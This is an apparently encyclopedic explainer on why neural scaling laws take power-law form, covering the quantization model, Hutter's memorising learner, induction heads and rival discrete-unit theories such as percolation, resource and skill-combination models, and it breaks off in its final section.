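# Discrete-unit theories of neural scaling laws, and methods that group examples by the model parts they use

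## Scaling laws, sudden abilities and the terms needed

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training gradually changes the parameters until the program does well on a collection of examples. When the network, its training data or its training time grows, its average error usually falls along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a rule for such a curve. Most work on scaling laws concerns language models, which predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

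Researchers have not settled why the curves have the shape they do. One family of theories holds that a network acquires knowledge and skills in separate pieces, each all at once, and that the smooth curve is the sum of many small drops in loss. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed such a theory and called the pieces quanta. Rival theories derive the same curve from learning that is gradual throughout. Related methods look for such pieces inside trained networks by grouping examples that rely on the same internal parts.

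### Cross-entropy loss

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that comes next. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits. For example, if "Paris" follows "The capital of France is" and the model gave it a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of 2 bits, or 1.39 nats. A probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of about 10 bits, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero.

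An example is one token to predict together with the text before it, and the loss on that token is the per-token loss. Scaling laws describe the average of this loss over a whole corpus, which can hide a wide spread. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for models from Pythia, a family of openly released language models of different sizes. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, but tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits dominated the mean.

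Even a perfect model could not bring the average loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose a document reports the toss of a fair coin. The best a model can do is give heads and tails a probability of one half each, for an average loss of 1 bit. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits half the time and 3.32 bits the other half, or 1.74 bits on average. The extra 0.74 bits come from the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) sets out the general rule that cross-entropy is the sum of the text's entropy, which is its unpredictability given the words so far, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) calls the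 entropy the irreducible loss and the divergence the reducible loss.

### Power laws and their exponents

A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic scaling law as a power law on top of a floor. For a network with N parameters it reads:

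L(N) = L∞ + A · N^(−α)

Here L∞ is the irreducible loss, A is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent. The symbols α_N, α_D and α_S stand for the exponents for parameters, data and training steps. Subtracting L∞ from both sides and taking logarithms gives log(L − L∞) = log A − α · log N. The reducible loss, L − L∞, is therefore a straight line with slope −α on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. The total loss L follows a curve that flattens as it nears L∞.

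In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic measurements for transformers, the design behind most current language models. Their networks ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding the embeddings for vocabulary and word positions, and their datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The exponent was 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, so doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. Their formulas did not include a minimum loss, although they noted that the trends must eventually level off because natural language has non-zero entropy. They also wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of the laws.

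Michaud and colleagues later measured an exponent of 0.083 for parameters on six Pythia models, after excluding the largest model, which did not fit the trend. With this exponent, doubling the parameters removes less than 6 per cent of the reducible loss, and multiplying them by ten leaves 83 per cent of it. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.083), or about 4,200, times as many parameters.

That figure depends heavily on the floor. Michaud and colleagues, like Kaplan and colleagues, fitted a formula without one, which treats the entire loss as reducible. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the same Pythia losses with a floor, which changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and cut the squared error of the fit almost tenfold. Leaving out the floor makes exponents look too small. If the true exponent were twice 0.083, halving the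 reducible loss would take about 65 times more parameters instead of 4,200, though there would also be less reducible loss to halve.

The Chinchilla study (Hoffmann et al., 2022) did include a floor. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports Chinchilla's language-model exponents as 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. These are not directly comparable with the 2020 values, because the two studies also counted parameters differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters and that the Chinchilla study counted every parameter.

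The entropy of natural language is unknown, so researchers estimate the loss floor by extending fitted curves beyond the models they have. Such estimates can be imprecise. The scaling law in *Predict before you train*, for models of particle-physics data, fitted almost equally well with any floor from 0 to about 0.2, because a change in the floor could offset a change in the data exponent. For text, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolated from publicly released models to a floor of about 0.59 bits per byte. The best model it used for reference, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.64 with 512 bytes of context. If the extrapolation is right, only about 7 per cent of that model's loss is reducible. A modest error in the floor would change that share a great deal, and would also change any exponent fitted to the reducible loss.

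### Zipf's law

Power laws also appear in language. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency in a large body of text is roughly proportional to one over its rank when words are ordered from most to least common. The second most common word therefore occurs about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often.

Rare words together make up a substantial share of text. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words that obeyed the law exactly, the top 100 words would make up about 46 per cent of all text. The 40,000 rarest would still account for about 14 per cent, although each would appear less than once in 100,000 words. A model that handled only common words would thus keep failing on rarer ones, and each further word it learned would help a little less than the one before.

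Writers on scaling often use "Zipfian" more loosely, for any list in which frequency falls as a power of rank, whatever the exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues note a common suggestion that power laws in the data give rise to the power laws in the loss. The discrete theories adopt this explanation, but use the frequencies of skills or facts instead of words.

### Gradients

Training lowers the loss in small steps, and the direction of each step comes from the loss gradient, a list with one number per parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. If a parameter's number is 2, lowering the parameter by 0.001 lowers the loss by about 0.002. A training step slightly lowers each parameter whose number is positive and raises each one whose number is negative.

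Training normally averages the gradient over a batch of examples, but each example has its own gradient. Comparing the gradients of two examples shows whether they depend on the parameters in a similar way, and one of the grouping methods is based on this comparison. If the two gradients are g₁ and g₂, a small step of −η · g₁ lowers the loss on the first example and changes the loss on the second by roughly −η · (g₁ · g₂). Here η is the step size and g₁ · g₂ is the dot product, the sum of the products of the gradients' matching entries. The step improves both predictions when the gradients point in similar directions, and barely changes the second when they are perpendicular.

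### Circuits and induction heads

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that together produce a given behaviour. The standard example comes from transformers, whose stacked layers each contain several attention heads. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to the current position, and its attention pattern sets how much comes from each token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a circuit of two attention heads that continues repeated text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the circuit raises the probability of "sat on the mat". The first head, in an earlier layer, copies information about the preceding token into each position. The second, called the induction head, uses that information to attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes that token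 more likely as the next output. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so the paper defines induction heads by a test on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises that token's score in the output.

Induction heads form abruptly. Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, which indicates how well a model uses earlier text. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15 nats. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there for the rest of training, in models of many sizes. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the average loss, which otherwise fell at a steadily slowing rate, showed a visible bump.

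Per-token losses on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* show that the models became much better in this window at completing the recurring phrase "The Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs". A copying circuit would produce both effects.

The circuit and the ability appear at the same time, but this alone does not prove that the circuit causes the ability, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also cautions. Olsson and colleagues therefore tested the link by altering the models. One-layer transformers cannot form induction heads, which need two heads in successive layers, and these models never gained much of the ability. A small change to the architecture that let a single layer do the same work gave one-layer models the ability and made the jump happen earlier in deeper ones.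 In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed nearly all of the ability. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational.

Later work has confirmed the sudden onset but also found that a circuit is not always a fixed set of heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a formula using only the number of sequences per training step and their length predicts when induction heads form. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, predicted and observed times correlated at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, traced three models of about a billion active parameters and found induction circuits within roughly the first 2 per cent of training. Of all the heads that belonged to a circuit either when it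 formed or at the end of training, only about a third belonged at both times.

A sudden change in behaviour can also have a gradual cause. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) identified the training examples that contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. The heads kept developing even when the experimenters masked 95 per cent of the training samples in the window around the jump. This evidence suggests that the model accumulates something steadily and that the ability appears once the total passes a threshold.

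### Smooth averages and sudden changes

The induction bump is unusual because it is large enough to show in the average loss, where most abilities would be undetectable. For example, a skill that matters for one token in 100,000 and cuts the loss on that token by 3 nats would lower the average by only 0.00003 nats, even if the model acquired it instantly. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the random starting point of training alone made their results vary by about 0.02 nats. They warned that smooth improvement in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Researchers have reported such changes as models grow, including in multi-digit addition, though others attribute many of the reported jumps to how tests score the answers.

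A smooth scaling curve is compatible with two accounts of learning. According to the quantization model, the curve is smooth because it averages many sudden changes, each too small to notice. Alternatively, learning may be gradual even on individual tokens and skills.

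## The quantization model: discrete units learned in order of use frequency

All-or-nothing learning can produce a power law even in a program that only memorises. In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), Hutter analysed such a program two years before Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model, and the two theories share most of their mathematics.

### Hutter's memorising learner

Hutter wanted to explain why the error of large networks falls so slowly as their data grows. Once a model with a fixed number of parameters has far more data than parameters, its error usually falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 1/2 or 1 depending on how error is measured. Large networks have smaller exponents, such as the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for language. Hutter conjectured that such small exponents require data of unbounded complexity, which no finite model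 could fully capture.

His toy model therefore has infinitely many features. Each example contains one feature, such as a word, which alone determines the correct label. The k-th feature appears with probability p_k. The learner stores every feature it encounters together with its label, so it answers correctly when a stored feature reappears and makes an error only when a feature is new.

After D examples, the learner still lacks feature k with probability (1 − p_k)^D. The next example contains that feature with probability p_k. Multiplying the two and adding up over all features gives the expected error:

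E(D) = Σ p_k · (1 − p_k)^D

If m features are equally common, this sum is (1 − 1/m)^D, or about e^(−D/m), so the error falls exponentially in D. If the frequencies are unequal, the sum is a mixture of exponentials that fall quickly for common features and slowly for rare ones.

Now let the frequencies follow a power law, with p_k proportional to k^(−(α+1)). The learner has almost certainly met every feature much more common than 1/D, so those features add little to the error. It has missed most of the features much rarer than 1/D. The boundary between the two groups lies at a rank n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the features beyond rank n have a combined frequency proportional to n^(−α). Putting the first expression into the second gives

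E(D) ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

With α = 0.5, the exponent is 1/3, and the error is about 9.4 per cent after 1,000 examples and 4.7 per cent after 8,000.

Hutter compared this formula with curves fitted to synthetic data, and the fitted exponents came close to the predicted 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.091 for α = 0.1. He also computed the curve for the first 20,469 words of a book, in which more than half of the different words occur only once. A power law fitted reasonably well at first, but the error later fell faster because the list of words was finite. The exponent also depends on how frequencies fall with rank. If they fall exponentially, the error still follows a power law, but with an exponent of 1, far above the values for large networks.

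Researchers outside deep learning had reached the same exponent. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, traces it to studies of debugging, assembly and repair work and gives a proof a few lines long. In Novikov's general model, the learner may be a person, a group or a machine, and the curve depends mainly on how often different situations arise. A power-law curve is therefore weak evidence about how a particular network learns. Novikov also shows that many gradually shrinking errors, with rates that follow a power law, can add up to a curve with the same exponent.

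Hutter described his model as "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", though he believed that it captured a true reason for the scaling laws. The model's main defect is that the learner never generalises, because nothing it stores about one feature helps with another. Hutter suggested a possible fix: if all inputs could be divided into fixed cells, each holding inputs similar enough to share an answer, the same mathematics would apply to cells instead of features. But he thought it more plausible that the division would change as the data grew, which would alter the scaling.

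### The three hypotheses

Michaud and colleagues in effect adopt the idea of fixed cells, but define each cell by the knowledge or skill its examples require. Research on small networks gave one reason to expect discrete skills. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, studied networks that first memorise the training examples for a task such as modular addition, then much later suddenly begin to solve new ones. They argued that phase changes, or sudden improvements in a capability during training, are a general phenomenon, and gave induction heads as an example from larger models. Michaud and colleagues cite Nanda's conjecture that phase changes are everywhere as a particularly strong influence on their work.

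Nanda did not extend the conjecture to memorisation. In a reply to a reader of the post, he guessed that a network memorises all its training examples gradually and in parallel, instead of fully storing one after another, but he had not properly tested this. If he is right, that is a problem for the quantization model, which counts the recall of a single fact as a possible quantum.

The question behind the model, as Michaud and colleagues put it, is how scaling changes what a network learns. Their answer consists of three hypotheses:

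- Many natural prediction problems break down into a list of quanta. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has.
- Some quanta lower the loss more than others, and an optimally trained network learns the most useful ones first. A larger network has the quanta of a smaller one and further quanta from later in the sequence.
- The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law.

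The name alludes to Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks. Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an "indivisible computational module" that might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. They give "2534 + 7261 =" as an example of text that a network needs a skill to continue. Memorising the answers to all sums of that size would use the network's capacity very inefficiently, so a good predictor of text must be able to add.

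The hypotheses are informal, and a network could satisfy some of them without the others. For instance, it might learn in discrete steps but in an order unrelated to use frequency, or larger networks might replace the methods of smaller ones instead of adding to them. Deriving the scaling law requires all three hypotheses and some simplifying assumptions.

### From use frequencies to the loss

Every example is monogenic in the basic model, which means that its prediction depends on one quantum. The use frequencies therefore add up to 1:

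p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all positive whole numbers k, and dividing by it makes the use frequencies add up to 1. The constant α must be greater than zero, because otherwise the sum would be infinite.

On the examples that rely on a quantum, the average loss is b before the network learns that quantum and a afterwards. Michaud and colleagues first assume that a and b are the same for every quantum. The most frequently used quanta are then also the most useful, so the network learns them in order of frequency. A network with the first n quanta has an average loss of

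L_n = a · (p_1 + … + p_n) + b · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Because all the frequencies add up to 1, the first bracket equals 1 minus the second. Substituting this gives

L_n = a + (b − a) · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The irreducible loss is a. The reducible loss is (b − a) times the share of examples that rely on a quantum the network lacks.

For large n, an integral closely approximates the remaining sum. The integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α, so

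L_n ≈ a + [(b − a) / (α · ζ(α+1))] · n^(−α)

The reducible loss is thus a power law in the number of quanta, with exponent α.

If α = 0.5 and b − a = 1, then ζ(1.5) is about 2.612, and the reducible loss is about 0.766/√n, which is 0.077 for 100 quanta and 0.038 for 400. The first quantum helps on 38 per cent of examples, while the hundredth helps on about one in 2,600. When the network learns the hundredth quantum, its loss drops by 1 on those examples but by only 0.0004 on average, which is too little to show as a step on a plot of the average loss.

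### Exponents for parameters, data and training steps

Turning a count of quanta into a scaling law requires separate assumptions about how many quanta the network can learn with a given number of parameters, amount of data or number of training steps.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C, so a network with N parameters has room for n = N/C quanta. The reducible loss is then proportional to (N/C)^(−α), so the exponent for parameter scaling is α_N = α.

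For data scaling, the assumption is that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. This case applies when training passes over the same data many times, so that the information in the data limits learning. A training set of D examples contains about D · p_k examples that use quantum k, so the last quantum the network can learn, n, satisfies D · p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^(−(α+1)), n is proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). The reducible loss is proportional to n^(−α), and therefore to (D/τ)^(−α/(α+1)), so the data scaling exponent is α_D = α/(α+1).

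Scaling with training steps depends on the assumption that the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k. The reasoning is that a rarely used quantum contributes little to the average gradient, so the network learns it slowly. This case applies when a network sees each example only once and the speed of training limits what it learns. If the first quantum takes T steps, the n-th takes T · n^(α+1). A run of S steps therefore learns n = (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta, which gives α_S = α/(α+1). The exponents for data and steps are equal, although they rest on different assumptions.

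The following values are for α = 0.5 and b − a = 1.

| Quanta learned | Reducible loss | Parameters needed | Examples needed | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.077 | 100 · C | 2,600 · τ | 1,000 · T |
| 400 | 0.038 | 400 · C | 20,900 · τ | 8,000 · T |
| 1,600 | 0.019 | 1,600 · C | 167,000 · τ | 64,000 · T |

Halving the reducible loss requires learning four times as many quanta. This takes four times the parameters but eight times the data or training steps, because later quanta are used less often. For example, the 400th quantum is used one-eighth as often as the 100th.

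The same comparison holds for any α. Halving the loss requires 2^(1/α) times as many parameters and 2^((α+1)/α) times as much data, and the second factor is exactly twice the first. For the Pythia exponent of 0.083, the 4,200-fold increase in parameters would correspond to an 8,500-fold increase in data. The theory also links the two exponents by the equation α_D = α_N/(α_N + 1), so measuring one gives a prediction for the other. It follows that α_D is always smaller than both α_N and 1.

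In this model, parameters and data limit the network separately. If the network has room for 400 quanta but its training set has enough data to learn only 100, it learns 100, and adding parameters doesn't increase that number. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that in real networks, larger ones learn more from the same data, so added parameters can partly make up for a shortage of data.

### What a threshold above one changes

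Hutter's learner learns each feature from one example, which corresponds to τ = 1. Raising τ shifts the loss curve without changing its exponent. A network that needs 100 examples per quantum needs 100 times as much data as Hutter's learner to reach the same loss. With α = 0.5, its reducible loss at any given amount of data is about 4.6 times as high.

A high threshold also makes learning follow the quanta sequence more strictly. Hutter's learner, which needs only one example of a feature, has a 37 per cent chance of missing a feature that appears once on average in a training set. It has a 14 per cent chance of missing one twice as common and a 39 per cent chance of learning one half as common, so chance strongly affects which features it knows near the boundary.

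Now suppose τ = 100. A training set expected to contain 120 examples of a quantum will contain fewer than 100 only about 3 per cent of the time. One expected to contain 80 will contain at least 100 only about 2 per cent of the time. Two networks trained on different samples would then learn nearly the same quanta, as the hypothesis about order requires.

Michaud and colleagues present this as an advantage over Hutter's model, in which single runs vary widely. Part of that variation arises because Hutter scores the learner on one new example at a time, so each score is either 0 or 1. When the expected error is 1 per cent, the standard deviation of a score is about 10 per cent, and a smooth curve would require averaging far more than 100 runs. Hutter shows that averaging the scores over the course of a single run removes most of this noise.

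### Relaxing the assumptions

The power law survives several departures from the basic model, though some of them change the exponent.

Loss reductions can be unequal. In one variant, Michaud and colleagues suppose that each quantum predicts a particular token, and that before learning it the network can only guess from overall token frequencies. The loss on its examples is then −log p_k before learning and zero afterwards, so a rare quantum brings a larger improvement each time it is used. The reducible loss becomes

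A · n^(−α) + B · n^(−α) · log n

where A and B depend only on α. Michaud and colleagues describe the logarithmic term as a small correction. Its effect on a fitted exponent can still be considerable. With α = 0.5, the loss between 100 and 400 quanta falls as if the exponent were about 0.37, and halving the loss from 100 quanta takes 6.3 times as many quanta instead of 4. The apparent exponent approaches 0.5 slowly and is still about 0.44 at a million quanta.

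In another variant, learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the correct token by a constant factor. This lowers the loss by the same amount for every quantum, so the power law remains exact even though the starting loss differs from quantum to quantum.

A steady trend in the reductions would have a larger effect. If the reduction shrank with rank as k^(−g), the parameter exponent would be α + g and the data exponent (α + g)/(α + 1). With α = 0.5 and g = 0.25, these are 0.75 and 0.5, but the equation linking the two exponents would predict a data exponent of 0.43. If instead the parameters needed for a quantum grew with rank as k^c, the parameter exponent would fall to α/(1 + c) and the data exponent would stay the same. Measured exponents that violate the equation could therefore mean that quanta differ in size or usefulness, rather than that they don't exist. But the theory becomes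 harder to refute if its defenders can choose g and c freely.

The network can also miss some quanta altogether. Suppose that it never learns every M-th quantum in the sequence, however large it grows, and that it learns all the others in order. The quanta at ranks M, 2M, 3M and so on have a combined use frequency of exactly M^(−(α+1)), because each has M^(−(α+1)) times the frequency of the quantum at rank 1, 2, 3 and so on. Once the network has reached rank n, its loss is approximately

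L ≈ a + (b − a) · M^(−(α+1)) + (1 − 1/M) · [(b − a) / (α · ζ(α+1))] · n^(−α)

The exponent is still α. The missed quanta add a constant to the floor and slightly reduce the part that still falls.

For M = 10 and α = 0.5, the floor rises by 0.032 when b − a = 1. The network lacks a tenth of all quanta but fails on only 3.2 per cent of examples in the long run, because it still learns the nine most common quanta. If it instead missed ranks 1, 11, 21 and so on, the floor would rise by 0.41, almost entirely because of the first quantum. The exponent would again be the same.

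A scaling exponent therefore cannot show whether a network has learned the full sequence. The raised floor can also distort the fit. For M = 10, the loss above the original floor a falls from 0.101 at rank 100 to 0.066 at rank 400, which gives an apparent exponent of about 0.3. The expected halving appears only after subtracting the raised floor.

Unreliable learning has a similar effect in Novikov's model. Each time a situation occurs, the learner masters it with probability w if it has not yet done so, and forgets it with probability u if it has. The share of situations it can handle then levels off at w/(w + u) instead of 1, but approaches that level with the same exponent. With w = 0.9 and u = 0.1, for example, the learner still fails on about a tenth of the situations it meets after long training.

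Hutter extended his model to noisy labels and found that the noise adds an irreducible term to the loss and, for squared error, a term that falls as 1/D. With power-law frequencies, the rest of the loss still falls as a power law with the same exponent, α/(α+1).

The list of quanta has to be long. If it ends at rank K, the reducible loss has no terms beyond K, so it reaches zero once the network has learned all K quanta. On a logarithmic plot, the curve bends downward well before that point, as it did in Hutter's experiment with the words of a book.

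Michaud and colleagues treat quanta as independent, but they concede that a hierarchy, in which some quanta require others, might be more realistic. A common skill that depends on a harder one would then be learned later than its use frequency suggests. They also say that many examples of natural text probably depend on several quanta, in which case the loss is no longer a simple sum with one term per quantum. They think their riskiest assumption is that everything a network learns is discrete.

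### Sudden abilities and forecasts

Michaud and colleagues argue for the theory on the grounds that one mechanism explains both why the average loss falls smoothly and why some abilities appear abruptly. They built a synthetic task, multitask sparse parity, to show that a network can produce both patterns.

The model may also explain why some abilities improve gradually and others suddenly. Michaud and colleagues cite Srivastava and colleagues (2022), who found both patterns across a large collection of tests for language models. Performance on a test should jump if the test depends on one quantum, or on several close together in the quanta sequence, and should improve steadily if the test draws on quanta spread widely along the sequence. Because this explanation can fit either pattern after the fact, it is testable only if someone can identify the quanta behind a test before seeing the results,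 for instance with Quanta Discovery from Gradients.

If the theory is correct, researchers could forecast when a network will acquire an ability by estimating how often it would help prediction in the training corpus. A skill that is useful a tenth as often as another should require ten times the data, whatever the value of α, because a network learns quantum k when D · p_k reaches τ. The number of parameters required does depend on α, because it depends on the skill's rank in the sequence. The less frequent skill has a rank number 10^(1/(α+1)) times as large, so with α = 0.5 it should require about 4.6 times the parameters.

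Comparing two skills in this way does not require knowing τ or C, provided that both skills have the same threshold and take up the same capacity. The frequency is harder to obtain. One can count how often a word occurs in a corpus, but to count the examples on which an ability would help, one must recognise them without a network that already has the ability. This is easier for addition, because a program can search for sums. There is no obvious way to count the examples for an ability such as following a legal argument, which may also need several quanta. A forecast would then have to find the rarest of them, because the network would not have the complete ability until it had learned that one.

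## Other accounts built on discrete units

The quantization model assumes that the frequencies with which quanta are used follow a power law, and that every quantum is a separate unit of fixed size, which a network either has or lacks. Several other accounts also divide what a network learns into units but drop one or more of these assumptions. Some give different scaling exponents, and others give the same exponents through a different derivation.

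### Clusters of inputs: the percolation model

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tried to derive the power law in use frequencies instead of assuming it. The derivation uses percolation theory, a branch of statistical physics that studies how random links join points into clusters.

Brill pictures all possible inputs as points on a grid, with one axis for each way inputs can vary. A link joins two neighbouring points if the same function gives the right output for both. Writing a sonnet and choosing a chess move, for example, call for different functions. Linked points form a cluster, and a network that learns the cluster's function can handle every point in it. Because a general-purpose network's input format is unrelated to the structure of its task, Brill treats the links as random, with the same probability p for each pair of neighbours.

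If p is below a critical value, called the percolation threshold, the points form many separate clusters, and if p is above it, one giant cluster contains most of the linked points. At the threshold, cluster sizes follow a power law, and on a grid with at least six dimensions the number of clusters of size s is proportional to s^(−5/2). Below the threshold, the same law holds up to a certain size, beyond which clusters become exponentially rare.

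Each cluster acts as a quantum, with a use frequency proportional to its size. The probability that a random point lies in a cluster of size s is proportional to s · s^(−5/2), or s^(−3/2), so the probability that its cluster has size s or more is proportional to s^(−1/2). Brill sets a cluster's rank k proportional to this second probability, which makes s proportional to k^(−2). Use frequencies in the quantization model are proportional to k^(−(α+1)), so Brill's model fixes α at 1, a parameter that Michaud and colleagues leave free.

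The ranking step is open to objection. A cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large, so each cluster should count once, but Brill's probability counts a cluster once for every point in it. Counting each cluster once makes s proportional to k^(−2/3), and frequencies that fall this slowly would have an infinite sum over an infinite list. Brill's simulations do not resolve this objection, because they grow each cluster from a starting point and so favour large clusters in the same way.

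Learning a cluster also takes more than one step in this model, because the network must approximate a function that varies across the cluster. If the network devotes n degrees of freedom to a cluster, the loss on it falls as n^(−c/d), where d is the cluster's intrinsic dimension (4 at the threshold). The constant c is 2 for a learner that approximates functions with flat pieces and 4 for one that uses sloping pieces, as many neural networks do. An optimal network gives the most capacity to the largest clusters and none to those beyond a certain rank.

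If c/d is much larger than α, the network models each cluster well with little capacity. The loss then depends mainly on how many clusters the network has reached and falls as N^(−α), as in the quantization model. If c/d is much smaller than α, the loss depends mainly on slow improvement within the largest clusters and falls as N^(−c/d). A network with c = 4 lies on the boundary between these cases, because c/d and α are both 1.

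Above the threshold, one function covers nearly all the data, rather than a list of subtasks. The network approximates this function ever more finely, as in the theory that links scaling to the dimension of the data manifold. The giant cluster still has about four dimensions just above the threshold, but far above it, the cluster has as many as the grid. In that case, a 100-dimensional grid with c = 4 would give an exponent of 0.04, and halving the loss would take about 34 million times the capacity.

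The model has no mechanism that moves real data towards the threshold. Brill suggests that people select datasets near it, because a network could only memorise data far below it and would learn data far above it extremely slowly. This is plausible, but no one can yet measure p for a text corpus.

Brill's account differs most clearly from the quantization model in how individual skills are learned. According to Brill, a network learns many quanta gradually and in parallel, so performance can improve smoothly even on a monogenic example. Performance can jump when the network first devotes capacity to a cluster, but the jump may be too small to notice.

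Brill tested the formulas with nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts a point's value from the closest training point, and told the learner which cluster each point belonged to. The loss curves matched the predictions. For this learner, c/d is 1/2, which puts parameter scaling on the smooth side of the boundary and data scaling exactly on it. Brill did not test neural networks or the regime in which discrete subtasks set the exponent.

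### Subtasks that compete for neurons: the resource model

*A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives a power law from gradual improvement alone. Its unit is a subtask with its own group of neurons.

They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons to compute x², and added a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero. Changing the importance of the task relative to the penalty changed how many neurons the network used, and the error was roughly inversely proportional to that number. They trained another network to square two separate inputs, with errors on one counting for more in the loss. Each neuron served only one of the two subtasks, and the ratio between the sizes of the two groups stayed constant as both grew.

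If every subtask keeps its share of the neurons, the total loss is inversely proportional to the number of neurons in use. Song and colleagues assume that this number and the network's depth both grow in proportion to its width. The parameter count N is roughly width² · depth, so it grows as the cube of the number of neurons, and the loss falls as N^(−1/3). This is close to the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34, though Song and colleagues concede that the match "could be a pure coincidence". Widening large networks without deepening them would be a better test, because it should raise the exponent to 1/2.

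This exponent does not depend on use frequencies, so it should be the same for every corpus. The argument works for a short list of subtasks but can fail for a long one. The loss is lowest when each subtask gets a share of the neurons proportional to the square root of its weight in the loss. If the weights follow the use frequencies k^(−(α+1)), these square roots have a finite sum only when α is above 1. With a smaller α and an infinite list, the loss would be lowest if the network ignored the rarest subtasks, and it would fall as n^(−α) in the number of neurons n. This is Brill's result for c/d = 1. The two sources of the power law can therefore operate together, and the one that reduces the loss more slowly sets the exponent.

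### Skills in combination

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, take the scaling law as given and ask what a falling loss implies about skills. They assume that understanding a text requires a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a large set. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model understands the text. A model's competence on a skill is the fraction of texts requiring that skill for which it answers correctly, so competence can take any value from 0 to 1.

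A model with a low average error could still do poorly on many skills if its errors were concentrated on the texts that need those skills. Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to bound how concentrated the errors can be. Because each text draws several skills at random, no small set of texts can contain a large share of the texts for many different skills. If a model fails on 10 per cent of texts and each text needs 8 skills, their basic theorem guarantees that at least 80 per cent of skills have an error rate of no more than about 31 per cent. With 16 skills per text, that limit falls to about 24 per cent.

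The argument extends to combinations of skills. Suppose a larger model halves the error from 10 to 5 per cent of texts. If the texts are joined in random pairs, the larger model fails on one or both texts in at most 10 per cent of pairs. Each joined text needs twice as many skills, which can be treated as the original number of random skill pairs. The guarantee that held for single skills in the smaller model therefore holds for pairs of skills in the larger one. Another halving extends it to groups of four. Under the Chinchilla law, each halving takes roughly ten times the parameters and data.

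With 10,000 skills there are about 400 trillion groups of four, far more than a training corpus can contain. A model that is competent on even a tenth of these groups must be able to combine skills in ways that were not in its training data.

Both the quantization model and Arora and Goyal's theory predict that networks learn frequent skills first. In the quantization model, an ability that needs several quanta is complete only when the network has learned the rarest of them. In Arora and Goyal's theory, competence on combinations of skills rises gradually and trails competence on single skills by a fixed factor in the loss. Their guarantee covers most combinations but not any particular one, and it assumes that skills are assigned to texts at random. Real texts probably violate that assumption, since skills such as algebra and proof-writing tend to occur together. *An Information Theory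 of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) builds on a similar graph and adds prerequisites, so that a model can acquire an advanced skill only after more basic ones.

### Waiting times: the semantic landscape

*The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) obtains a power law without relying on power-law frequencies. In this account, a network follows one overall algorithm for turning inputs into predictions at any point in training. Small changes to the algorithm often make the predictions worse, so the network has to cross a barrier to reach a better algorithm, and each crossing is a discrete unit.

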